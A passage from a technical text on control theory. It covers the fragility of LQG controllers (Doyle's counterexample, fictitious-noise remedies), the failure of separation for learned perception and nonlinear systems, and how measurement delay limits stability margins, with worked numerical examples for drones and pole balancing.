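In other words, g never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. An extra gain m brings the loop to the edge of instability when m·g = −1, or g = −1/m. That point is inside the circle for any m above one half, so the gain can fall by half or rise without limit. A lag rotates g without changing its size, and any g of size 1 outside the circle is at least 60° away from −1, so the phase margin is at least 60°. With several motors, each can vary independently within these limits, according to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023).

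Lehtomaki and colleagues show that these guarantees require the weight R to be diagonal, and construct a regulator with a non-diagonal R whose gain margin is arbitrarily small. The inequality also holds only in continuous time, whereas onboard computers work in discrete steps. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) give a discrete-time regulator with full knowledge of the state that becomes unstable after a rise in gain of less than 2√σ, where σ is the weight on the command. At σ = 0.0001, that rise is less than 2 per cent.

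### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle asked which of these margins survive when a Kalman filter supplies the state. He showed with one small example that none do. The example has two states and runs in continuous time, with a dot for the rate of change:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The best regulator gain is f for both states and the best filter gain is d for both, where

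f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the true effect of the command be m times what the filter assumes. In continuous time, the loop is stable only if all the coefficients of its characteristic polynomial (the polynomial whose roots are the eigenvalues) are positive. Only two of them depend on m, which gives two necessary conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

For q = σ = 60, both gains are 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must exceed 0.92. The complete stability test raises this limit to 0.93. The second condition becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. The loop therefore becomes unstable if the effect of the command rises by more than 1 per cent. The thrust of a drone's motors can change by far more than that as the battery runs down. If both states were known exactly, the same regulator gain would keep the loop stable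 for every m above 0.2.

The margin shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow. It stays small even as both approach zero, because f and d then approach 4 and the gain still can't rise by more than 6.25 per cent.

The separation proof fails if the vehicle's response is mBu but the estimator assumes Bu, because the two terms no longer cancel and (m − 1)Bu remains in the error equation. The command and the error now affect each other, so the zero block that kept the eigenvalues apart is gone. In the earlier one-dimensional example, this modestly narrows the range of tolerable gains, from 0.29–3.14 to 0.44–2.35. Doyle's loop is much more sensitive because it combines high gains with two eigenvalues at −0.13, close to instability. When m only just exceeds the limit, the state diverges slowly, doubling about every 16 seconds at m = 1.02 with time in seconds.

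Lee and colleagues call their discrete-time version of the example contrived, with no immediate physical application, but they find similar fragility in a plant that is stable by itself. In their version, σ is both the sensor noise and the weight on the command. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 multiplies the extra cost of a small modelling error by about 1,000, so a better sensor and a more aggressive controller together make the design more fragile. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that reinforcement learning can reproduce this fragility.

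Engineers have also met this problem in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG designs with the LIGO observatory's hand-tuned controller. Every LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin.

### Adding noise that isn't there

Doyle's note ends with a suggested remedy, which is to design the filter for more noise than the vehicle has. The designer adds a fictitious disturbance, usually where the command enters. This raises the filter's gain, so the estimate follows the measurements more closely and depends less on the modelled effect of the command. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) describes an adjustment procedure that brings the loop as close as desired to how it would behave with the full state.

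The higher gain also reduces performance because it lets more real sensor noise through to the motors. This table shows the tradeoff for Doyle's example with q = σ = 60. The fictitious noise acts only on the second state, and the costs are for the real noise and the correct model.

| Intensity of fictitious noise | Stable range of m | Cost relative to the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.93–1.01 | 1.0 |
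| 100 | 0.74–1.09 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.56–1.24 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.41–1.55 | 9.9 |

Tolerating a 24 per cent rise in gain more than triples the cost here, partly because the example is so extreme.

Noll adds in *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* that the procedure doesn't work for non-minimum-phase systems, many of which first move the wrong way when commanded. He proposes fixing the required robustness and minimising the original cost function under that constraint. This gives better performance for the same robustness, but the separation principle no longer applies and the designer has to solve a harder optimisation problem.

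### An average cost under a correct model

Even with a perfect model, the theorem concerns only an average. Suppose an LQG controller holds a drone's position with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and there is a wall 40 cm to one side. With Gaussian noise, the probability that the drone is at least four standard deviations off toward the wall is about 1 in 32,000. If the position takes ten roughly independent values a second, the drone reaches the wall about once an hour. The quadratic cost of a 40 cm deviation is 16 times that of a 10 cm deviation, whether or not the wall is there. Raising Q makes large deviations rarer, but no finite Q rules them out, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

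If the model is wrong, the theorem no longer guarantees even average performance. According to Noll, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in a 1975 simulation of rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention a study of the Trident's depth controller in which the loop became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit. The theorem leaves out such limits because it assumes a linear model, in which doubling the command always doubles the effect.

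*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller built on a slightly wrong model still keeps the system stable, and that the bound on its extra cost grows with the square of the model error, so halving the error quarters the bound. How small the error has to be for this to hold depends on the system, and for Doyle's it has to be very small.

Lehtomaki and colleagues recover the regulator's full margins with a Kalman filter in the loop, provided the filter has the correct model of the changed vehicle. If a damaged propeller halves the effect of a command, the filter's model has to be updated to match, even though the margins were supposed to cover changes that nobody knew about.

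## Why do linear-Gaussian guarantees fail for learned components?

The proof that an LQG controller is the best possible assumes a linear model, Gaussian noise of known size, a quadratic cost and an estimation error that the command can't influence. Learned controllers and learned perception usually break several of these conditions. Sometimes this only raises the average cost, but it can also make the loop unstable, even when the estimator and controller each work well on their own.

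### When the command changes what the sensor measures

In the LQG problem, commands don't affect the accuracy of the state estimate, but on a drone with a fixed forward camera, they can. To accelerate at 5 m/s² in level flight, the drone has to pitch itself and its camera down by about 27°. If the camera sees 30° above and below its axis, a landmark straight ahead moves almost to the top edge of the image. A slightly stronger acceleration command would push the landmark out of view.

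This is an example of the dual effect, in which a command also changes what the sensors reveal. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, studied it in a model that is otherwise linear, quadratic and Gaussian. The measurement is y = (C₀ + C₁u)x + v, so the command u sets the sensitivity of the sensor. In one dimension, leaving out the parts that u can't change, the cost of a command is

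J(u) = αu² + 2βx̂u + γ/((C₀ + C₁u)² + κ)

The first two terms are the classical cost, which is lowest at u = −βx̂/α. The third is the cost of the uncertainty that remains after the measurement. It has the same form as a Kalman filter's error variance, with κ as the noise variance divided by the variance of the prediction. With α, β, x̂, C₀ and C₁ all equal to 1, κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the costs are:

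| Command u | Classical terms | Uncertainty term | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| −0.41 | −0.65 | 0.45 | −0.21 |
| −1 (classical) | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1.59 | −0.65 | 0.45 | −0.21 |

The classical command makes the sensitivity exactly zero, so the sensor outputs only noise. A small change to the command in either direction lowers the cost. At x̂ = 1, the commands −0.41 and −1.59 tie for best. The best command is near −0.41 when x̂ is slightly below 1 and near −1.59 when it is slightly above. A linear function of the estimate can't make that jump, and Sattar and colleagues prove that the optimal controller for such systems isn't linear.

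They also show that the Kalman filter can diverge when commands stay small. This is a problem for a classical controller, whose commands shrink as the vehicle approaches its target.

In *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026) built a controller that plans over both the state estimate and its covariance. It predicts how both will change under a sequence of future commands and searches for the sequence that minimizes its objective. It then applies the first command and plans again from the new estimate.

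On a simulated system of three independent position-and-velocity pairs, this planner reduced the average cost by 38.8 per cent, from 930 to 569. The part of the cost due to commands rose from 54 to 146, while the part due to being off target fell from 876 to 423. On a randomly generated system, the average cost fell by 16.9 per cent. The settings suited the method, because the sensor provided almost no information unless the controller issued a sizeable command. The advantage shrank when the sensor worked better without a command, when commands were penalised more heavily, or when the system was more stable. The planner also needs much more computing time and has no stability guarantee.

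A neural network could learn to probe in this way, but only if its training includes the sensor, because a policy trained on the true state earns no reward for a manoeuvre that improves the estimate.

### Perception errors of unknown size and shape

A Kalman filter weights each measurement by its assumed noise. For a learned perception network, that noise estimate usually comes from test images, but the real error changes with the place, light and weather. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The estimator with the lowest mean squared error under the learned noise statistics tends to do badly when the real statistics differ. More varied training data makes the estimator more robust but limits its accuracy in normal conditions.

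The one-axis filter from earlier shows why. Suppose its predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and a camera network's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in daylight and 0.5 m at dusk. After one correction, the standard deviation of the actual error is:

| Noise the filter assumes | Error in daylight | Error at dusk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 m | 0.09 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.22 m | 0.12 m | 0.25 m |
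| 0.50 m | 0.17 m | 0.19 m |

At dusk, the filter tuned for daylight doubles its initial error but still outputs a standard deviation of 0.09 m. Dusk barely affects the most conservative filter, but in daylight that filter's error is nearly twice as large as necessary.

A network's errors also tend to persist, whereas LQG theory assumes independent noise. If low sun shifts a network's output by 20 cm, it may shift 30 outputs in a row by the same amount in the same direction, and their average will still be 20 cm off.

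The error distribution may also have more than one peak. Suppose a drone is hovering in front of one of two identical doorways, 4 m apart in the same wall, and the camera image is the same at both. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the two positions, a point in front of solid wall where the drone certainly is not. If the task is to fly through the left-hand door, the controller moves the drone 2 m to the left and then forward. Whichever door it started from, the drone hits the wall, although flying straight ahead would have been safe.

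Under a quadratic cost, moving 2 m left would be the right decision because it leaves the drone 2 m from the left-hand door either way. The average squared distance is then 4 m², whereas staying put gives either 0 or 16 m², an average of 8 m². But the cost of hitting a wall isn't quadratic. A mean and a covariance can't represent "one door or the other", so the controller must either have both hypotheses or look for something that distinguishes the doors.

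Even with a single peak and known noise, the estimator with the smallest average error may not be the safest. Fu (2004), in *On Separation Principle for Linear Quadratic Control with Input Saturation*, gives an example that departs from the linear model only by limiting the command. The system is x⁺ = 1.05x + u + w, where the command u is limited to ±1, the disturbance w stays within ±0.9, and the sensor noise stays within ±0.95.

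A crude controller that feeds back the raw measurement, u = −y, keeps the state between −2 and 2 forever, but the best linear filter with the optimal gain doesn't. Although the filter's typical error is smaller than the sensor's (a standard deviation of 0.43 against 0.55), its worst error is larger (1.57 against 0.95) because it also carries forward the effect of past disturbances. In a long enough run of bad noise, the controller corrects too late. After 91 steps of the worst case, the state passes 38, where even a full command can't bring it back.

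With independent noise, such a run is extremely rare, and Fu proves only that it will happen eventually, not how soon. If errors persist, as they can in a network's output, long runs in one direction are much more likely.

### How far an error moves the command

In an LQG loop, an estimation error e changes the command by Ke wherever the vehicle is, but with a neural network controller the change depends on the state. For example, suppose a policy steers a drone back to a centre line with a command of size tanh(20y), where y is the estimated distance from the line in metres and 1 is full command. When the drone is on the line, a 5 cm error raises the command from zero to 76 per cent of its maximum. When the drone is half a metre to the side, the command is already almost at its maximum, and the same error barely changes it.

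The standard measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, which *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines in the usual way. For a policy π, it is the smallest number s for which

|π(x₁) − π(x₂)| ≤ s|x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs. In other words, s is the steepest slope anywhere.

A bound on the vehicle's motion follows if the policy works well with the true state. Suppose that any two paths of the vehicle would then approach each other at a rate of at least λ, and that one unit of command changes the vehicle's motion by at most b. An estimation error of at most ε changes the command by at most sε. It therefore pushes the vehicle off its ideal path at a rate of at most bsε, while the policy closes the gap d at a rate of at least λd. The two balance at

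d = bsε/λ

which is the input gain times the slope times the error bound, divided by the convergence rate.

Suppose a policy controls a drone's speed by tilting it, and each radian of tilt gives about 10 m/s² of acceleration at small angles. The policy's steepest slope is 0.2 radians of tilt per m/s of estimated velocity, and its slowest convergence rate is 2 per second. If the velocity estimate is off by up to 0.3 m/s, the speed stays within 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.3 m/s of its ideal value. For a policy with the same slowest convergence rate that is ten times steeper in some places, the bound rises to 3 m/s.

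The bound no longer holds if the vehicle leaves the region where b, s and λ apply. For example, a drone at its maximum tilt can't respond to a further deviation, so λ drops to zero while the drone stays at that limit. A late measurement also adds to ε.

The formula also treats ε as fixed, but a perception network's error often grows as the vehicle moves away from familiar conditions. If the error is at most ε + cd, the bound becomes

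d = bsε/(λ − bsc)

With the gentler policy, this doubles the bound to 0.6 m/s at c = 0.5 and leaves no bound at c = 1. With the steep policy, there is already no bound at c = 0.1. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves a result of this kind for linear systems with a learned perception map. If a robustness condition holds, the vehicle stays in a region around the training data where the perception error is bounded. The condition is harder to meet if the planned path strays from the training data.

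Finding s for a real network is also hard. Multiplying together the largest gain of each layer gives a safe upper limit, but usually a very loose one. Four weight matrices with a gain of 3 each give a limit of 81, though the true slope may be far smaller. Searching for the steepest point gives only a lower limit, because the search can miss a steeper point.

Designers can limit a policy's slope during training, but a policy that is too flat may not stabilize the system. For example, the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u diverges under any linear gain below 0.2. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, earlier work on humanoid robots mostly applied the same limit in every direction, mainly to reduce shaking. A drone without satellite navigation would benefit from a looser limit on its policy's response to tilt than to position, because its tilt estimate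 is much more reliable.

### Two stable parts, one unstable loop

For linear systems, a stable controller and a stable estimator always make a stable loop if the model is right, although Doyle's counterexample shows how little model error that loop may tolerate. Nonlinear systems don't have even this guarantee. Praly and Arcak (2004), in *A relaxed condition for stability of nonlinear observer-based controllers*, discuss this system:

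ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁² + u

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁²

The sensor measures x₁ exactly but doesn't measure x₂. Given the true x₂, the command u = −x₂x₁² would cancel the nonlinear term and leave ẋ₁ = −x₁, which decays to zero. An estimator for x₂ can run a copy of the second equation using the measured x₁. Its error then obeys ė = −e and also decays to zero.

When the controller uses the estimate, the cancellation is incomplete and ex₁² is left over. Writing x for x₁ and letting the error decay at any rate k, the loop becomes

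ẋ = −x + ex²

ė = −ke

The substitution z = 1/x makes the first equation linear: ż = z − e. For a positive starting state x₀ and starting error e₀, the solution is

1/x(t) = eᵗ [1/x₀ − e₀(1 − e^(−(1+k)t))/(1 + k)]

where the plain e before the bracket and in the exponent is the number 2.718. The state becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The second term in the bracket rises towards e₀/(1 + k), so this happens in finite time whenever x₀e₀ exceeds 1 + k.

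With k = 1 and x₀ = 2, a starting error of 0.9 gives a product of 1.8, below the limit of 2. The state climbs to 3.3 after 1.1 seconds and then falls back to zero. A starting error of 1.5 gives a product of 3, and the state becomes infinite after 0.55 seconds. By then the error has shrunk steadily, but only to 0.87.

The error in this example doesn't depend on the command, so the loop satisfies the condition that fails for a moving camera. The loop still fails, because the error's effect on the vehicle grows with the square of the state, faster than the estimator can reduce the error. A real vehicle would hit an actuator limit or the ground before its state became infinite.

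Andrieu and Praly (2009) describe another system in which a separately designed controller and estimator produce the same escape to infinity.

### Where separation survives

When the example starts close to the target with a small error, x₀e₀ is below 1 + k and both x and e decay. This is typical of smooth systems, because they behave almost linearly close to an equilibrium and the block-triangular argument applies to the linear approximation. Sassano and Astolfi's *A Local Separation Principle via Dynamic Approximate Feedback and Observer Linearization* develops a local result for one class of nonlinear systems. Local results alone don't establish how far from the equilibrium they hold.

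A faster estimator enlarges the safe region. With k = 3, the limit in the example is 4, so the loop stays stable when the state starts at 2 and the error at 1.5. For any bounded set of starting conditions, a large enough k works, but no single k works for every such set. Control theorists call this kind of result semiglobal.

In *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, Khalil and Praly (2013) show that a fast estimator can cause a large, brief error in the velocity estimate at startup. Their example is a simple mass that starts at rest, 1 m from its target. The estimator's initial position estimate is zero, so it treats the 1 m difference as sudden movement and produces a very high velocity estimate. With a time constant of 0.01 seconds, the velocity estimate peaks at around 50 m/s and the command at around −100. A faster estimator makes the peak briefer but proportionally higher,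 so the mass's velocity still changes by about 2 m/s, regardless of the estimator's speed.

Their remedy is to cap the command. In the simulation, a limit of ±4 makes the kick negligible, and the motion then approaches what the controller would achieve with the true state. Combining a fast estimator with a capped command gives a semiglobal separation principle for a broad class of nonlinear systems. Many neural policies already cap their commands, because their output layer keeps each motor command between zero and full power. The command in Fu's example was also capped, but the filter's largest errors let the state drift too far for a full command to bring it back. The semiglobal result covers only starting states from which the capped controller can recover, and the fast estimator's error becomes small before the state leaves that region.

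The first requirement is harder to meet. Khalil and Praly show that, with measurement noise of size μ and an estimator time constant τ, the remaining error is at most c₁τ + c₂μ/τ for constants c₁ and c₂. A faster estimator lags less but amplifies the noise more. With the best τ, the bound is proportional to the square root of μ, so halving the bound takes a sensor with a quarter of the noise. If μ is the error of a perception network in poor light, no choice of τ makes the estimate good.

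Redesigning the estimator can help more than speeding it up. Praly and Arcak keep the controller from the blow-up example and replace only the estimator, which makes the loop stable from every starting point. The new estimator corrects itself more strongly as x₁ grows, so the error decays fastest when it is most dangerous. This design requires a precise model of how the error interacts with the vehicle, and nobody has such a model for a typical perception network.

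Separation can also hold when the vehicle never enters the states where separation would fail. Derpich and Yüksel prove that certainty equivalence holds if the size of the estimation error is the same across a set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one, even if the error would differ under other policies. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a limit M and noisy outside it. Disturbances are bounded and the classical controller always keeps the state within M, so that controller is optimal. A learned perception network that works well within its training conditions resembles this sensor, but applying the result to it requires a guarantee that no gust or bad estimate can push the vehicle outside those conditions.

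Another approach is to train the controller and estimator together. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) does this with neural networks and a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall along every path, as energy does in a damped pendulum. This produces a stability certificate for the whole loop that holds from a region of starting conditions. The controller receives the raw measurement as well as the estimate, because the estimate alone may not be enough for nonlinear systems. The certificate covers only the model used in the proof, so it applies to a real camera only if that model describes the camera's errors.

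### Approximate separation through differential privacy

*Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2021) recovers part of the separation principle by limiting how much the command can depend on the estimate. Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics that would look nearly the same if one person's data changed. Pacelli and Majumdar similarly require a controller's commands to be nearly the same for the true state and for a slightly wrong estimate.

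Their controller picks its command at random, with a probability proportional to

p(u) exp(−βH(x̂, u))

Here p is a default distribution that does not depend on the state, and H is the expected cost of the command and everything that follows it. At β = 0 the estimate has no effect on the command, and as β grows the controller becomes more likely to choose the command with the lowest H. If H changes by at most l per unit of state, an estimation error of size ε changes the probability of any command by a factor of at most exp(2βlε). With β = 1, l = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.11. When commands have no upper limit, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

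From this they derive a bound on the extra cost of using the estimate:

extra cost ≤ (1/β) × average of exp(2βlε + D)

where D measures how far the controller departs from the default distribution. Engineers can measure every term in a laboratory without running the estimator in the loop. They can therefore develop the two parts separately and still bound the cost of joining them, which is the sense in which the method approximates separation.

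The bound may be very loose. It never falls below 1/β, even when the estimate is perfect and the extra cost is zero. The exponents also add up over several steps. If each step contributes 0.1, the error factor is 3.7 after 13 steps, but about 5 × 10²¹ after 500 steps, or one second of flight for the Delft racing drone. Pacelli and Majumdar leave open how tight the bound is.

Their simulations are more encouraging than the bound. In one, a robot has to get past a wall with a narrow gap on the direct route and a wide gap further away. As β falls, the robot switches to the wide gap, which leaves more room for error. In another, a small quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has to return to hover over 13 steps. With a noisy estimate, a moderate β gives a lower average cost than the controller that is optimal for the true state.

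That held for a linear model too, which seems to contradict the separation theorem. This happened because the simulation had no Kalman filter, and its estimate was just the true state plus independent noise. A Kalman filter would already have discounted the noisy reading, so part of the advantage probably comes from doing what a filter normally does.

### Learned controllers on a hard-to-observe system

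A network with enough training might still find a way around the problem. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, using a task where theory sets a limit for every controller. A simulated cart must balance a 1 m pole for 10 seconds. The camera captures the pole only up to a certain height, and the controller must rely on the position of the highest visible point.

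When the top is hidden, the pole can begin to fall while the cart moves so that the visible point stays still. The lower the point, the more this hidden motion resembles an ordinary fall. Let p be the factor by which an ordinary fall grows in each time step and q the factor for the hidden motion. Robust control theory then says that any controller that balances the pole must amplify some sensor noise by at least

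(pq − 1)/|p − q|

which becomes very large as q approaches p.

Xu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning policy that received the last 200 position readings. They compared it with H∞ control, a linear method that uses a model fitted to data to minimise worst-case amplification. In separate conditions, the controllers received the exact position, the position a neural network extracted from depth images, or the position it extracted from colour images. The table shows the least possible amplification, calculated from the formula above, and the share of 100 trials in which the pole stayed up.

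| Visible height | Least amplification | Learned policy: exact / depth / colour | H∞: exact / depth / colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% / 100% / 58% | 76% / 66% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% / 99% / 1% | 57% / 41% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% / 69% / 0% | 26% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Both kinds of controller got worse as the limit rose, and noisy sensing hurt more when less of the pole was visible. The perception errors averaged only 0.03 per cent of the position range (roughly 0.5 mm) for depth images and 0.25 per cent (roughly 4 mm) for colour images. With the top 10 cm hidden, the difference between those two errors reduced the learned policy's success rate from 99 to 1 per cent.

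The H∞ controller usually failed at once when the pole started tilted too far, because its linear model was accurate only near the upright position, but it needed far less data. Its lower scores therefore don't show that learning is better in general. The formula also doesn't explain every result. At 0.7 m the learned policy failed even with exact readings, when there was no sensor noise to amplify. Learning was also slower at lower heights. Xu and colleagues suspect that on such hard tasks only a nearly optimal policy earns enough reward to learn from.

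*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) later compared learned policies on an easier task, swinging up a simulated pendulum. Some of the networks had a built-in limit on their slope. Under normal conditions, an unconstrained network and one with a slope limit of 4 performed about equally well. When the measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds or given small worst-case errors, robustness closely followed the slope limit, and policies with lower limits performed better.

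## What does a late or missing measurement do to the loop?

Even without a radio link to delay measurements, a vehicle has delays from its cameras, networks and motors. It must also handle measurements that never arrive.

### Where the delay comes from

The Delft racing drone does everything on board, and delay builds up at each stage:

- Exposure: the camera needs time to collect light. Its rolling shutter also reads the image row by row, so different rows show slightly different moments.
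- Image transfer and network inference: the image has to reach the computer, and the gate-finding network has to process it.
- Filtering: smoothing mixes new readings with old ones, so the output lags. The drone smooths its accelerometer readings before comparing them with a model's predictions, and it smooths the predictions in the same way so that both lag equally.
- Control: the policy issues a new command every 2 ms.
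- Actuation: motors can't change speed instantly. In the model used for training, a motor takes 25 ms to complete 63 per cent of a change.

In simulations of the drone, Bahnam and colleagues delayed images by 17 ms and IMU readings by 0.5 ms. At 28 m/s the drone travels 0.48 m in 17 ms, so a position taken from the image is off by that distance. On a straight stretch, a controller using that position would start its next turn 0.48 m too late.

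Rotation adds to the error because the drone works out its position from the direction of a gate. At 10 radians per second, an uncorrected delay of 5 ms puts that direction off by about 3°. If the gate is 5 m away, the calculated position shifts by 25 cm.

Delay also limits how fast a drone can fly and still dodge an obstacle. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) calculates that maximum speed from the sensing range, the interval between images, the processing time and the time the drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) adds the time the software takes to decide to evade, and also considers moving obstacles.

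A drone can sometimes fly faster safely with a fast network than with a slower, more accurate one. In the analysis in *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), a network that sometimes misses an obstacle has to run several times before the drone can rely on it, and each run adds delay. Even with these repeated runs, the faster, less accurate network raised the theoretical safe speed by about 77 per cent, to 16 m/s with a sensing range of 3.5 m. At that speed, the drone has 0.22 seconds to detect and avoid an obstacle.

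### Why delay destabilises a loop

A late correction can push a vehicle the wrong way. Suppose a drone has to follow a centre line, and its controller commands a sideways speed towards the line equal to k times the measured distance. With a delay τ, the distance x obeys

ẋ(t) = −k x(t − τ)

Let k be 5 per second, and let the drone start from a hover 1 m to the right of the line. Without delay, it glides back to the line. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it overshoots slightly and settles. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the controller is still responding to measurements from the right-hand side when the drone crosses the line, so it keeps pushing the drone left. The drone swings 1.5 m to the left, then 2.1 m to the right, and the swings keep growing. The loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2, which here means a delay of less than 0.31 seconds.

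Engineers usually calculate this limit from the loop's response to sine waves. A delay τ doesn't change the size of a sine wave of frequency ω, but it shifts the phase by ωτ radians. At the crossover frequency, a signal comes back from a trip round the loop at its original size. The loop becomes unstable when the delay's phase shift at that frequency uses up the phase margin, so the longest tolerable delay, or delay margin, is

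delay margin = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency

The delay a loop tolerates is its phase margin in radians divided by its crossover frequency. A phase margin of 60° is 1.05 radians, so the loop tolerates about 105 ms of delay at a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, but only about 35 ms at 30 radians per second. An uncompensated image delay of 17 ms would use up almost half of that 35 ms. The 60° that the linear-quadratic regulator guarantees therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed delay tolerance, because a more aggressive design has a higher crossover frequency and tolerates less delay. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of these ratios, as Middleton and Miller (2007) point out in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*.

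### A limit for unstable vehicles

Slowing the controller down is not always an option. A balancing robot, for instance, has an unstable mode, a pattern of motion that grows as e^(pt) unless something corrects it. If a push starts the robot falling and the first measurement of the fall arrives τ seconds later, the deviation has grown by a factor of e^(pτ) by then. No controller can prevent that growth unless it anticipates the push.

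The same factor limits how well a linear controller can keep measurement errors out of the vehicle's motion. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove this using a function T(s), the loop's response to measurement error. At s = iω, the size of T is the factor by which an error oscillating at frequency ω shows up in the motion. The proof has four steps:

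1. At s = p, the vehicle's response to commands is infinite. This forces T(p) = 1 for every linear controller that stabilises the loop.
2. The delay contributes a factor e^(−sτ) to T. This factor has size 1 at every real frequency ω, but equals e^(−pτ) at s = p.
3. The rest of T must therefore equal e^(pτ) at s = p, to make the product 1.
4. By the maximum modulus theorem, the rest of T can't be larger at s = p than its peak over the real frequencies. At some real frequency, T therefore amplifies the error by at least e^(pτ).

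For a pendulum of length l balanced on a much heavier cart, p = √(g/l). The table gives the smallest possible peak amplification for three lengths.

| Pendulum length | Amplification at 0.1 s delay | Amplification at 0.3 s delay | Upper limit on the delay margin, 2/p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 1.37 | 2.6 | 0.64 s |
| 0.5 m | 1.56 | 3.8 | 0.45 s |
| 0.25 m | 1.87 | 6.5 | 0.32 s |

Leong and Doyle use 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. With that delay and a 0.5 m pendulum, a 1 cm measurement error at the worst frequency moves the tip by at least 3.8 cm. A designer can reduce the amplification over one range of frequencies, but only by increasing it at other frequencies.

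The last column comes from Middleton and Miller, who prove that no linear controller with fixed gains can have a delay margin above 2/p. Approaching that limit would be impractical, because at τ = 2/p the peak amplification is at least e², or about 7.4. For systems with several unstable modes, the exact maximum was in general still unknown in 2018. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) calculates delays that some controller can certainly tolerate in these systems.

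Leong and Doyle show that the amplification factor from hiding part of the pendulum multiplies the factor from delay. In Xu and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment, hiding the top 20 cm gave a limit of 2.9. A delay of 0.1 seconds would raise this to about 4.0, slightly above the limit of 3.9 at which every controller failed.

A hovering drone is an easier case. In the simplest model, a push makes it drift at a constant speed, so p is zero and the amplification limit is 1. Middleton and Miller prove that a linear controller can then have as large a delay margin as the designer wants. But the controller has to be slow, which lets the wind push the drone further off course.

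### What is known for nonlinear and learned controllers

A neural network controller is still subject to the amplification limit when the vehicle's dynamics are linear. *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants* (Khargonekar and Poolla, 1986) shows that nonlinear controllers do no better than linear ones at minimising worst-case amplification. The result also covers discrete-time systems with a delay of a whole number of steps, because such a delay only adds states to the linear model. Xu and colleagues likewise apply their limit to every possible controller when the pole is near upright, where it behaves almost linearly.

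The 2/p limit is weaker. According to Middleton and Miller, linear controllers whose gains vary periodically can have any delay margin, so a network that changes its behaviour over time might also exceed 2/p. Exceeding it would have little practical use, because at twice the limit the amplification is at least e⁴, or about 55.

It is harder to show that a particular network tolerates a particular delay. The phase margin doesn't carry over straightforwardly to nonlinear systems, so *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* works directly with the delay margin, which it describes as extremely difficult to determine.

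The delay margin that engineers can prove may also be much smaller than the real one. In an example from *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015), the linear part of the loop has a delay margin of 2.05 seconds. One standard method guarantees only 0.06 seconds, and a better one guarantees 1.96. With the nonlinear part included, the guarantee drops to 1.09 seconds, although the loop may tolerate more. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) lists certifying stability as an open problem for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

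A network's tolerance of delay can also depend on where the vehicle is. Suppose the earlier policy's command is tanh(20y) and a full command is a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Close to the line, the policy behaves like the linear controller with k = 20, which tolerates a delay of 79 ms. With a delay of 100 ms, the drone comes back from half a metre away but never settles. Because its speed is capped, it can go at most 10 cm past the line before the command reverses, so it weaves from side to side within a band 20 cm wide. That might be acceptable in a wide corridor. In a vehicle with an unstable mode, the cap doesn't limit the deviation in this way, because a large enough deviation grows faster than a full command can correct.

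### Missing measurements

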